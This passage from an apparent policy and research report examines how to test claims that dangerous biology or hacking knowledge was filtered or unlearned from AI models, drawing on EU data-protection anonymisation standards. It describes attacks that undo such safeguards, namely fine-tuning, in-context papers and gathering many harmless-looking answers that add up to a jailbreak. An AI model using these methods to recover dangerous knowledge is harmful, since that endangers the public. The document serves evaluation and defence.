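These questions test reading comprehension, so the result doesn't show that a filtered model could help someone carry out a procedure. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote the paper, they thought a model would add little here, since a person who can search for a text can also read it. The lead author has since changed his mind. In a forum post, O'Brien (2026) writes that he based his earlier view too much on the chatbots of 2025, and that AI agents now help him a great deal with programming even though he already knows how to code. He thinks filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering".

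None of this rules out the claim that the weights hold no dangerous knowledge. But that claim does not establish that the model cannot help with dangerous work. To claim that as well, a developer has to test the model with the texts in its context.

### Making filtered models harder to teach

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to improve on dropping whole documents by removing individual tokens, so that a harmless article could stay in the training data without its two sentences about a drug. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they dropped whole documents instead, the model matched one trained on unfiltered data with about 1/30 of the computing.

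Other researchers let the model learn from dangerous text but confine what it learns. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved some of a model's weights for biology. Only these weights changed when the model trained on text labelled as biology, and they were switched off when it trained on text labelled as safe. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The method slowed learning of other subjects by about 6%. A developer who used it would also have to delete every copy of the model saved before the reserved weights were set to zero, because those copies still hold the knowledge.

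In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression by training a model on filtered text and periodically applying gradient ascent to the unwanted material during the same training. This makes the subject harder to teach, but describing it as "never learned" would be misleading because the unwanted texts changed the weights. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the weights may therefore carry information about those texts.

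The table shows how much text an attacker needed to make each model predict the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Study | Method | Weights | Text needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Dropping documents | 1.8 billion | 1.5 times as much as after RMU |
| Rathi and Radford | Removing tokens | 1.8 billion | 13 times as much as after RMU |
| Shilov and colleagues | Dropping documents | 254 million | 85 to 92 million tokens, against 13 million after RMU |
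| Shilov and colleagues | Reserved weights | 254 million | 92 million tokens, against 13 million after RMU |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering plus suppression | 1 billion | More than 20 times as much as after filtering alone |

In this table, the estimated advantage of dropping documents over unlearning ranges from 1.5 to about seven times, and O'Brien and colleagues report an advantage of more than ten times over the safeguards they tested. The studies differ in subject, model size and measure of success, so an assessor should not apply one model's ratio to another. Many attackers also don't need to match an unfiltered model across a whole subject, and someone who wants only a few facts could succeed much earlier.

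A developer who already has an unfiltered model can try distillation, training a new model to imitate an existing one. Lee and colleagues applied it to models that had unlearned Korean, or multiplication and division, through standard methods such as RMU. Each new model behaved like the unlearned one but took much longer to relearn the subject. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this evidence comes from models with at most 500 million weights and attacks of at most 500 steps. Distillation also depends on how well the knowledge was suppressed in the first model, because the new model can learn anything that still shows in the first model's outputs.

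### What developers have found

O'Brien wrote that the filtering study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had reached conclusions similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*, but that both studies were hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI.

A more recent example comes from Moonshot AI, which announced the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning. The model then scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without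 filtering, the score would have risen by 57.2 points, and filtering prevented 9.5 of them, or about a sixth:

$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} \approx 17\%$$

Part of the explanation may be that Moonshot did not train the new model from scratch. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that it has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filter could not remove anything that Kimi K3 had already learned. Moonshot also said it aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. The scores support a claim that filtering reduced this ability somewhat, but they would contradict a claim that the ability was gone.

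Some developers of biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have also left out sensitive data, such as sequences from certain viruses. An attacker often has an easier task with these models because public databases hold many viral sequences, sorted by species and already in the form that the model reads, so there may be little to collect or rewrite. This may help explain why Maiwald and colleagues could undo the filtering of protein models with so few resources. The language-model results should not be used to support a claim about a biological model.

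### How filtering can fail

No filter catches everything. In a test on labelled documents, the list of terms in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the documents about risky biology, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. If a training set contained a million risky documents, a filter with that success rate would miss about 18,000, not far short of the 24,453 papers that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. The filter could miss a larger share of real training data, because people discuss the same facts in forms that look nothing like a scientific paper. To prepare their classifier for this, O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. Their main training data was in English, so a developer with multilingual data would have to solve the same problem for each language.

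A model can learn from small amounts of data that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from a few phrases scattered through English documents. When they added random errors to a fairly accurate classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Shilov and colleagues tried to keep Spanish out of a model trained on children's stories in two languages. Filtering quickly became less effective as they let mislabelled Spanish stories through, while reserved weights lost less of their effectiveness. A developer can compensate by removing everything even slightly suspicious, but then the model also loses more harmless knowledge.

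Even after perfect filtering, a capable model might work out the missing facts from the science left in its training data. A reader of O'Brien's posts objected that a model that has never seen bomb instructions might still answer a question about building a compact device that releases a lot of energy very quickly. The reader noted that language models had so far been poor at this kind of reconstruction, but expected models that reason better to manage it. *Deep Ignorance* cannot settle this question, because its models were small, had not been trained as assistants and answered multiple-choice questions. A tester should therefore ask indirect questions, let the model reason at length before answering, and give it the tools that users will have.

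Results from small models also may not hold for large ones. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is about 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse once models can learn a dangerous skill from a few examples the filter missed. In their fine-tuning attacks, larger models also needed less text relative to the computing used in their original training. O'Brien expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models improve. A developer of a large model could test several smaller versions to see how the results change with size, but should still attack the model it plans to release.

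### What the evidence supports for each attacker

The evidence for the removal claim is fairly good when the user has only a hosted service and no relevant texts, at least for models of the size tested. O'Brien and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, and separately ran an automated search for a string that would draw out correct answers. The filtered models held up well against both on questions that didn't show answer options. The claim is much weaker if the service can search the web, because the model may then find the missing text itself. The provider can screen what the model retrieves and writes, so the assessor should test the whole service, not just the model.

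Filtering helps most clearly against a customer who can fine-tune a hosted model on a few hundred examples. Fifty documents were enough to restore the biology score of a model treated with RMU, but the filtered models withstood far larger attacks. Filtering also holds up better under harmless training. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change.

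A small group with open weights can afford the computing, so the claim depends on which texts the group can get. The developer could state a limit, for example that the model stays below a certain score after training on 300 million tokens from a described collection. *Deep Ignorance* supports such a claim for its own models. It does not support the claim that a small group would be unable to make the models useful, because fine-tuning together with text in the prompt defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

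None of these studies shows that filtering would stop a well-funded organisation that can commission texts and train for months. Filtering helps against theft in one way, because there need not be an earlier version of the model that contains the knowledge. But a developer that trains an unfiltered model to measure the filter's effect creates a version that does contain it. The developer should make that model as small as the comparison allows, and guard or delete it afterwards.

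## Deciding whether the remaining risk is insignificant

If none of a developer's planned attacks recovers the knowledge, an assessor still has to decide how much that proves. In paragraph 55 of Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB warns that withstanding widely known, state-of-the-art attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. Its examples, from December 2024, include membership inference (working out whether somebody's data was in the training set) and regurgitation, in which a model repeats its training data. Removal claims are tested with different attacks, but the warning applies to them too. RMU protected one model against a long automated prompt search, but fine-tuning on fifty documents undid its effect on another. An assessor who had seen only the search results would have misjudged the risk from anyone able to fine-tune the model.

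An assessor can't run attacks that don't exist yet, so they need another reason to expect those attacks to fail. The EDPB looks for that reason in how the developer built the model. It tells authorities to examine the choice of training data, any filtering and the training method, and to ask whether audits or code reviews confirm that the developer did what it planned. No single item on its list is conclusive. This approach favours removal claims based on filtering, because if the documents never entered the training data, an unknown attack has little to recover. A developer that used RMU has no comparable argument, because the method may only obscure the knowledge. The same failed attacks are therefore weaker evidence for a claim based on RMU than for one based on well-documented filtering.

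### Every item, not the average

Developers usually report an average score, but EU law requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant for every person in the data. According to the EDPB, if anonymisation works for some people in a dataset and fails for others, the holder must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data unless they handle the two parts separately. A developer can't separate weights this way, by publishing a model and holding back the part that contains one fact. If the rule were applied strictly to dangerous knowledge, one recoverable item would defeat the claim for the whole model.

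Such a rule would require the developer to list the items, test each one, and report the highest recovery rate for any single item as well as the mean. If an attacker reliably recovered 12 of 1,000 facts, the developer could not defend its claim by citing the mean of 1.2%. It could drop those 12 from its list and make a narrower claim, but it would then have to repeat the attack, because the first attempt may have missed some of the remaining 988 by chance.

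The strict rule is easier to defend for people than for facts, because each person in a dataset is entitled to protection, whereas many facts about a virus are of little use on their own. The invented claim for Model X therefore sets an average limit for all 1,000 facts and a separate limit for each of the 20 critical ones. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided that someone other than the developer helps choose the critical facts, because the developer has an interest in keeping that list short.

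### Answers an attacker can rely on

The attacker in Example 20 of the EDPB's draft guidelines inferred one salary correctly but could not tell which one was correct, so the inference did not count. An assessor of a removal claim can likewise disregard correct answers that the attacker cannot tell from wrong ones, but has to check that the attacker really is guessing.

Two models can have the same average score even though an attacker can get usable knowledge from only one of them. For example, an attacker might ask each model 1,000 questions, 100 times each, and take the most frequent answer to each question. Both models get 40 questions right. The first model's correct answers are scattered at random, so any given answer has a 4% chance of being right. The second model gives the same answer more than half the time on 50 questions, and 35 of those answers are right. An attacker who sees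 an answer repeated that often can be about 70% sure of it. They could discover this pattern by first asking about facts they already know.

Before marking each answer, the tester should therefore record how confident the attacker is in it, then report accuracy at each level of confidence. The allowance also shrinks when answers are easy to check. A program can test thousands of candidate attacks on a piece of software, so a developer that claims to have removed hacking knowledge can rarely argue that the attacker wouldn't recognise a correct answer.

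### How much a clean result rules out

A test with no successes doesn't show that the success rate is zero. The formula for repeated queries also gives an upper limit on that rate. At 95% confidence, the limit is the success rate $p$ at which $n$ independent trials would still all fail 5% of the time:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Deeb and Roger held out 157 questions at a time. If an attacker recovered none of 157 facts, the limit would be

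$$1 - 0.05^{1/157} \approx 0.019$$

or about 1.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

The meaning of the 1.9% depends on whether the tester asked for many facts or for one fact many times. If the 157 facts were a random sample from 10,000 that the claim covers, about 190 of the 10,000 could still be recoverable. If the tester instead asked for one fact 157 times, each attempt could have a 1.9% chance of success. At that rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have an 85% chance of getting the fact.

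The trials also have to be independent. If the 157 questions come from 20 papers, and the facts from each paper either all return or all stay hidden, the tester has only 20 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to 14%. When the attack uses fine-tuning, a single training run followed by 157 questions is only one trial of whether the attack works, because another run with different settings or a different random order of examples might succeed. If ten independent runs all fail, the upper limit on the chance that the next one succeeds is still 26%.

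Multiple-choice tests need a different calculation because guessing alone gets about 39 of 157 questions right. The assessor has to estimate how far the unlearned model's true score could exceed the reference model's. In the earlier example, the unlearned model scored 36%, the reference model 35% and the original model 70%, so the observed gap between the unlearned and reference models is one percentage point. With 157 questions, the upper limit on that gap is about 10 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The attack seemed to recover 3% of the lost knowledge, but the result is also consistent with a recovery of as much as 28%.

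Setting a limit for every item greatly increases the number of attempts needed. With the 3,000 attempts per prompt suggested for Model X, each fact that exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000 has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. To be 95% confident that none of the 20 critical facts has passed this way, the tester needs about 6,000 attempts for each, or 120,000 in total. For 1,000 facts, the tester needs about 9,900 attempts for each, or 9.9 million in total. That is feasible only if a program, rather than a virologist, can grade the answers.

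### Numerical thresholds for health data

The EU and UK legal tests do not put a number on "insignificant" or "sufficiently remote", but some regulators that publish health data do. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, publishes clinical trial reports after drug companies have anonymised them. It advises companies to keep the probability of identifying a participant at or below 0.09. Companies can estimate this probability by dividing 1 by the number of participants who share the traits an outsider might know, such as age, sex and country. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, explains that 0.09 corresponds to at least 11 people in every group of similar participants. Health Canada recommends the same figure.

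For public release, the EMA advises companies to use the maximum risk across all records, not the average. *The Costs of Anonymization* explains that the maximum applies to an attacker who knows a particular person is in the data and looks for them, while the average is the success rate of an attacker without that knowledge. The two can differ widely. Suppose that in a file of 1,000 people, 900 are in groups of 100 and the other 100 are in pairs. The average risk is 5.9%, which is under the threshold, but everyone in a pair has a risk of 50%.

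The EMA calls 0.09 "conservative" and bases it on a US Institute of Medicine report and on precedents for the public release of health data. Those precedents are mostly rules about the smallest group an agency will publish, and they vary. A minimum of five people, which is common, implies a probability of 0.2, and a minimum of 20 implies 0.05. The threshold is therefore a convention that has worked reasonably well, not the result of weighing harm to patients against the value of the data. Companies may use another figure if they justify it. A poster from PHUSE, an association of people who work with clinical data, argues that the threshold should reflect how sensitive the data is.

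The European Medicines Agency's presentation on the early reports, *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070*, also noted "limited confidence" in the assumptions about the threshold, the data set and the types of attack. The agency's *Summary of changes* (2025), which covers the latest revision of the guidance, lists no change to the threshold.

Some evidence suggests that the threshold protects people in practice. Branson, Good and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, tested an anonymised report on an eye drop for diabetic patients having cataract surgery. The anonymisers had altered the report until the upper 95% confidence limit of the estimated risk was no higher than 0.09. A separate team then tried to identify the 500 American participants, using death records, social media, freedom of information requests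 and other sources. The team found six suspected matches after an average of 24.2 hours' work on each, and had low confidence in all of them.

Six suspected matches in 500 is 1.2%. In earlier studies, only about 23% of suspected matches were correct, which would suggest one or two real identifications here. Branson and colleagues could not check the matches, because the drug company held only codes for the participants. The test also involved only one report and one team, and the low average does not show that every participant's risk was below 0.09. An assessor of a removal claim should still use the threshold as the anonymisers did, by comparing it with the upper bound on the risk.

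### Whether a threshold suits catastrophic harm

Applying the 0.09 figure to dangerous knowledge would be a mistake. It is the chance that one guess among 11 similar people is right, and the guesser usually cannot confirm the guess. An attacker can ask a language model the same question repeatedly. If each answer had a 9% chance of being correct and the attacker could recognise the correct one, the attacker would have a 91% chance of obtaining it within 25 attempts.

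Severity is a bigger difficulty. The legal standard concerns the likelihood of identification, but the ICO also tells organisations to consider the consequences, and notes that disclosing the address of somebody in witness protection does more harm than disclosing an average person's. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 0.09 is acceptable for a given harm to one patient, and that an attack with a weapon would do 10,000 times as much harm. Keeping the expected harm the same would require a probability of

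$$\frac{0.09}{10{,}000} = 0.000009$$

A tester would need about 330,000 independent trials without a success to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low. That may be possible when each trial is a prompt, but not when each is a separate fine-tuning run.

Recovering a dangerous fact from a model is only one step towards an attack. Someone must also want to hurt people, obtain materials and do skilled work without getting caught, so society can tolerate a higher chance of recovery than of attack. How much higher depends on how likely those other steps are, which tests of the model can't measure. A developer that relies on those steps to excuse a weak test result should have to provide evidence that they are unlikely.

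For the most dangerous knowledge, then, a numerical limit is useful mainly for rejecting claims that the knowledge was removed. If the developer sets the limit before testing, it cannot later decide that whatever the tests found was acceptable. A model that exceeds the limit fails, but staying below it is not enough to establish the claim, which also depends on how the developer trained the model and on restrictions on access.

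### One model, three releases

The verdict can change with the form of release even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the developer of a hypothetical Model Y has applied unlearning to the 1,000 virology facts from the claim for Model X. Before unlearning, Model Y answered 60% of the multiple-choice questions about these facts correctly. Before testing, the developer adopts the two limits from that claim. Model Y may score at most 5 percentage points above the reference model, and it must answer each critical prompt correctly in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts.

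The table shows invented results for the first limit. The last number in each row is the upper 95% confidence limit on the gap.

| Release | Reference model after attack | Model Y after attack | Gap, in points | Upper limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | 27% | 28% | 1 | 4.3 | Supported |
| Hosted fine-tuning | 31% | 34% | 3 | 6.4 | Not established |
| Open weights | 33% | 58% | 25 | 28.5 | Refuted |

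With **queries only**, even the upper limit is below 5 points. The tester also made 6,000 attempts with each prompt about a critical fact and never got a correct answer. The assessor can therefore accept that the remaining risk from somebody who can only send text is within the stated limits. But the open-weight result shows that most of the knowledge is still in the weights, so the verdict for the hosted service as a whole also depends on evidence that nobody is reasonably likely to steal the weights.

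With **hosted fine-tuning**, the developer screens uploaded training files and rejects those about virology, so the attacker can use only ordinary biology texts and general instructions. The gap of 3 points is below the limit, but the true gap could be as large as 6.4, so the test neither supports nor refutes the claim. If the gap stayed at 3 points, the tester would need about 3,000 independent questions to reach a conclusion, and rewordings of the same fact would not count as independent. The assessor also has to test the screening, because accuracy rises to 52% when the tester switches it off, and a customer who can disguise a virology text would therefore defeat the claim.

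An inconclusive result should count against the developer. The EDPB takes a similar position on personal data. If an authority has assessed the documentation and still cannot confirm that a developer took effective measures to anonymise a model, it may conclude that the developer has failed to meet its duty to demonstrate compliance. Model Y should therefore stay closed to fine-tuning until a larger test gives a conclusive result.

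With **open weights**, there is no screening. A small group with $10,000 of computing can bring Model Y almost back to its original score, while the same attack barely helps the reference model. The removal claim therefore fails, and testing with more questions would not change that. The developer could still publish the model without the claim, but would then need a different argument that publication is safe, for instance that the knowledge adds little to what is already public.

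### The record

In paragraph 58 of the Opinion, the EDPB lists what a developer's documentation should ideally include when the developer claims that a model is anonymous. With small changes, most of the list also applies to claims that dangerous knowledge was removed from a model.

| For a claim of anonymity | For a removal claim |
|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessments, including any decision that none was necessary | An assessment of how people could misuse the knowledge, with reasons for leaving any subject out |
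| Advice from the data protection officer | Advice from subject experts and safety staff, including their objections |
| Design measures, the threat model behind them, and the steps taken for each source of training data | The attacker profiles, and what the developer filtered or unlearned from each source |
| Measures taken throughout the model's life | Every stage of training, with a cryptographic fingerprint that ties the tested weights to the released ones |
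| Evidence of theoretical resistance to attack | The reasons for expecting untested attacks to fail |
| Who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results | The same, plus the limits set in advance, the number of runs and the upper confidence limits |
| Information for deployers about remaining risks | A notice to customers or downloaders naming the attackers that the claim does not cover |

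The EDPB also mentions the ratio of training data to parameters, which can affect how much a model memorises. The ratio is less useful for testing a removal claim, because a model can learn a fact from many documents without memorising any of them.

The record should include the tests that went badly. Suppose a developer tries ten variants of an unlearning method, each just above its limit, and uses a test that wrongly passes such a model 5% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one variant passes is

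$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

An assessor who sees only the successful variant would think the evidence much stronger than it is. The developer should therefore disclose how many variants it tried and retest the chosen one on questions it did not use to make the choice.

A developer could publish the parts of the record that cover its method, attacker profiles and results, while keeping the list of dangerous facts confidential. The EMA similarly publishes each company's anonymisation report alongside the clinical data, and companies have had to use a standard form since the 2025 revision. A standard form for developers would also make omissions easier to notice.

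### Who should test

The ICO lets an organisation combine its own motivated intruder test with one run by outsiders, and combining them makes the most sense for a removal claim. The developer's staff know how the unlearning worked and where it might be weak, but they have reasons to want the model to pass.

In the study by Branson and colleagues, the team that attacked the report had taken no part in anonymising it. The team returned only summary results, so neither the sponsor nor the anonymisers learned which participants it suspected it had identified. Developers could copy this separation of roles, but it was incomplete because the paper's co-authors include employees of Novartis, the parent company of the trial's sponsor, and of Privacy Analytics, which did the anonymising. An independent tester of a removal claim should have the right to publish an unfavourable summary, and its fee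 should not depend on the result.

Independent evaluators need enough access to a model to test claims about it, but their access is often limited. Those who can only send queries can support just the narrowest of the three verdicts on Model Y. To assess a claim about open weights, evaluators need the weights, enough computing power to fine-tune them, the reference model and the confidential list of facts.

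### What AI law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later.

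The code's requirement is close to the legal idea of means reasonably likely to be used. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 as requiring providers to draw out a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, that match what potential misusers could do and how people will use the model. A provider that planned to publish a model's weights but had tested its unlearning only with prompts would therefore struggle to show that it had met this standard.

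Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluations. An encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes two exemptions: one for a provider that cannot find a qualified evaluator, and one for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Similarity depends on benchmark results and other characteristics, such as architecture. Such similarity is a poor basis for a removal claim. Lee and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture and almost identical outputs, and one relearned Korean much faster.

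These duties apply to few developers. The chairs who drafted this part of the code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The largest models in *Deep Ignorance* took about $3 \times 10^{22}$, roughly 300 times less. A small open-weight model with a removal claim could therefore be exempt from the requirement for outside testing.

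American state laws focus more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A removal claim made without proper testing might fall under that prohibition, though nobody appears to have brought such a case. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

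Published frameworks leave developers much freedom. METR (2025) offers an example they can adapt, with sections on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the effectiveness of mitigations and the qualifications of evaluation teams. A developer could use those sections to commit to limits and attacker profiles for its removal claims, but none of these laws appears to prescribe such limits or profiles.

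### When to assess again

A verdict applies to one set of weights, one form of access and the attacks known on the test date. The EU code requires providers to carry out the risk assessment before releasing a model and again before a significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Even a small update can matter for a removal claim, because ordinary fine-tuning has restored some unlearned knowledge. The developer should repeat at least the attacks that need few resources after any further training.

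The EDPB notes that a leak may also require a new assessment if the original one relied on keeping some information confidential. The verdict on Model Y under query-only access relies on keeping the weights secret, so it would lapse as soon as somebody stole them. The developer should also reassess when a user reports extracting the removed knowledge. If an organisation identifies people in supposedly anonymous data it has received, the ICO requires it to tell the supplier. Licences for AI models could include a similar duty, with a private channel for reports so that nobody has to post the recovered knowledge online to prove they extracted it.

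Regular reviews are necessary even when nothing obvious has happened. The ICO recommends reviewing highly sensitive data more often. If a hosted model fails a review, the developer can turn off fine-tuning or replace the model within hours. Nobody can recall published weights, so the developer can only withdraw the claim, stop distributing the files and warn companies that run the model.

A developer can reduce the risk of a failure after publication by opening access in stages. It could first offer the model as a hosted service, then give the weights to a few outside testers under contract, and publish the weights only after those testers have had time to try their own attacks. The hosted stage alone would not be enough, because users of the service cannot try the fine-tuning attacks that matter most after publication.

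## Where dangerous knowledge differs from personal data

To reach the verdicts on Model Y, the assessor lists facts about a virus, attacks the model and counts how many of the facts the attacks recover. This treats the facts much as data protection law treats the patients in a hospital file. But a patient's record describes one person and exists in few places, while a fact about a virus may be in any textbook, follow from other facts, or become dangerous only when combined with them. Anonymity tests have also failed on personal data, and critics blame the choice of attackers, a step that removal tests share.

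### Knowledge that anyone can look up

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes privacy as the most viable use of unlearning, because the developer removes specific, identifiable pieces of data. Dangerous knowledge rarely comes in such distinct pieces. Bogen and colleagues accept that some data, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, has a high potential for harm by itself, but much of what could help someone build a weapon also has ordinary uses and is in libraries. A developer might therefore object that a model should not fail a test for knowing what anyone can look up.

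Data protection law gives this objection less support than it seems to. The No Inference criterion ignores inferences that somebody could draw from general knowledge or from data about the population at large, but by this the EDPB means conclusions extrapolated from a sample that no longer have any connection to the individuals in it. The exclusion covers the link between smoking and lung disease, but not a politician's home address, even after a newspaper has printed it. Applied to a model, the exclusion lets an assessor discount answers that the model could give without the removed documents, which the reference model already measures. It doesn't justify discounting an answer just because it is also on the web.

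Public availability matters for a different question, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it. Researchers call this uplift. They measure it by comparing a group given a model and internet access with a group given only internet access.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, did this with 57 biology novices and eight sets of computer-based tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a more skilful user might have gained more.

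Laboratory work gave a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without models over 39 four-hour sessions. The main test was to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus, using a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect in either direction. The group with models did get further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4 times, but the interval around that estimate (0.74 to 2.62) was also consistent with no effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful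 resource.

Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones are more capable, so neither result is a safe guide to what a current model adds. Nor did either study test a removal claim. For that, a tester would need a third group. Suppose 30% of people succeed at a task with only the internet, 50% with the original model and 35% with the unlearned one. Unlearning would then have removed three quarters of the added help:

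$$\frac{50 - 35}{50 - 30} = 75\%$$

With 77 people per group, however, the 5-point difference between the unlearned model and the internet would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 670 people per group, which is hardly practical for an eight-week laboratory trial. Developers could run such trials occasionally to check how well cheaper tests predict real help, but not for every release.

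Letting a developer subtract whatever is available elsewhere also creates a problem if "elsewhere" includes other companies' models, because every developer can then point to the others and none has to remove anything. Both studies avoided this by barring the comparison group from using language models, and an assessor should do the same.

A model can help a lot without supplying any missing facts. In one of the virology tasks used by Zhang and colleagues, both groups received the published paper that described the method, so the task mostly compared how well people understood a paper with and without a model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could also answer questions about dangerous papers when the prompt included the text. The best reply to the objection is therefore to test two claims separately, because a developer may be right about one and wrong about the other. An assessor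 should judge whether the knowledge is gone by comparing the model with a reference model, and whether its removal makes people safer by comparing the model's users with people who have only the internet.

### Harmless facts that combine

A model can also pass a test on every fact in an annex and still be dangerous, because it may rebuild the missing ability from what it has kept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that works out how to exploit a security flaw by combining basic programming concepts. The user may also already have the knowledge the model lacks. Bogen and colleagues describe somebody who knows nearly everything needed to make a toxic molecule and asks the model about a single chemical reaction. The answer is innocuous by itself and would remain so for almost any other user.

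Privacy law has long dealt with this problem. One of the EDPB's examples is a set of unnamed 24-hour location tracks from a phone app. A single position reveals little about anyone. But if a track shows the same user in one residential building every night and one commercial building every working day, it reveals where that user lives and works.

In *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, Stalla-Bourdillon (2026) reports that France's highest administrative court applied similar reasoning in February 2026. Companies in the Cegedim group held data on 13.4 million medical consultations and about 78 million pharmacy customer codes. The records had codes instead of names, but they showed age, sex, illnesses, medicines, dates and sometimes the exact time of a visit. The French data protection authority found that somebody with ordinary spreadsheet software could reconstruct a patient's path through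 the health system and identify individual customers. The court agreed that the data was personal, even though nobody had actually identified anyone.

The law requires linked data to be tested against all three criteria again, as well as each part separately. This is harder with dangerous knowledge because the assessor has no list of outcomes to look for, whereas a privacy assessor knows that a successful combination points to a person. There are also too many combinations to try. A list of 1,000 facts contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, not counting combinations with the harmless facts that the model was supposed to keep.

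Starting from the task is more practical. A tester can ask the model to plan a whole procedure, or to find out why one went wrong, and have experts grade the result. Using a harmless stand-in, as in the laboratory trial's virus task, avoids revealing how to carry out a dangerous procedure. The removal claim would then need to list the tasks the model can no longer help with, as well as the facts removed. Barez and colleagues expect developers to revise such lists several times as they discover new ways for a dangerous ability to appear.

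#### Measuring what an attacker learns

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) come close to directly applying an anonymity test to dangerous knowledge. They argue that AI developers are repeating a mistake from the early days of privacy research, when data holders deleted names but overlooked what people could infer from the remaining data. Safety tests usually check whether any single answer is forbidden, but Glukhov and colleagues measure how much an attacker has learned by the end of a conversation, even if each answer looks harmless.

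Let $p_{\text{before}}$ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer to a dangerous question before the conversation, and $p_{\text{after}}$ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

$$p_{\text{after}} \times \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become. Multiplying by $p_{\text{after}}$ gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly sure. If confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is about 1.98, using natural logarithms. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker's confidence is still below 1%.

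The test used biology and chemistry questions from WMDP that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. A small language model attacked a larger one protected by the filter. On the biology questions, collecting harmless-looking answers gave the attacker about twice as much information as a standard jailbreak.

The measure closely resembles the No Inference criterion, although Glukhov and colleagues don't refer to the GDPR. The EDPB also compares what someone believes before and after seeing the data, and counts an inference only if the data changes that belief significantly. In both cases, the result depends on what the attacker knew at the start, so an assessor who assumes an ignorant attacker will miss the user who needs to learn only one reaction.

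Glukhov and colleagues also define a safeguard that limits the expected leakage from each answer to a small amount $\varepsilon$. If the attacker fixes $k$ questions in advance, the total can reach $k\varepsilon$, plus an extra amount if the answers reinforce one another. With a limit of 0.01 per answer, 100 questions could leak 1.0, about half of what it takes to go from 10% to 90% confidence. A lower limit makes the model less useful to everyone. Glukhov and colleagues prove that some loss of usefulness is unavoidable, because honest users often want the same information as attackers.

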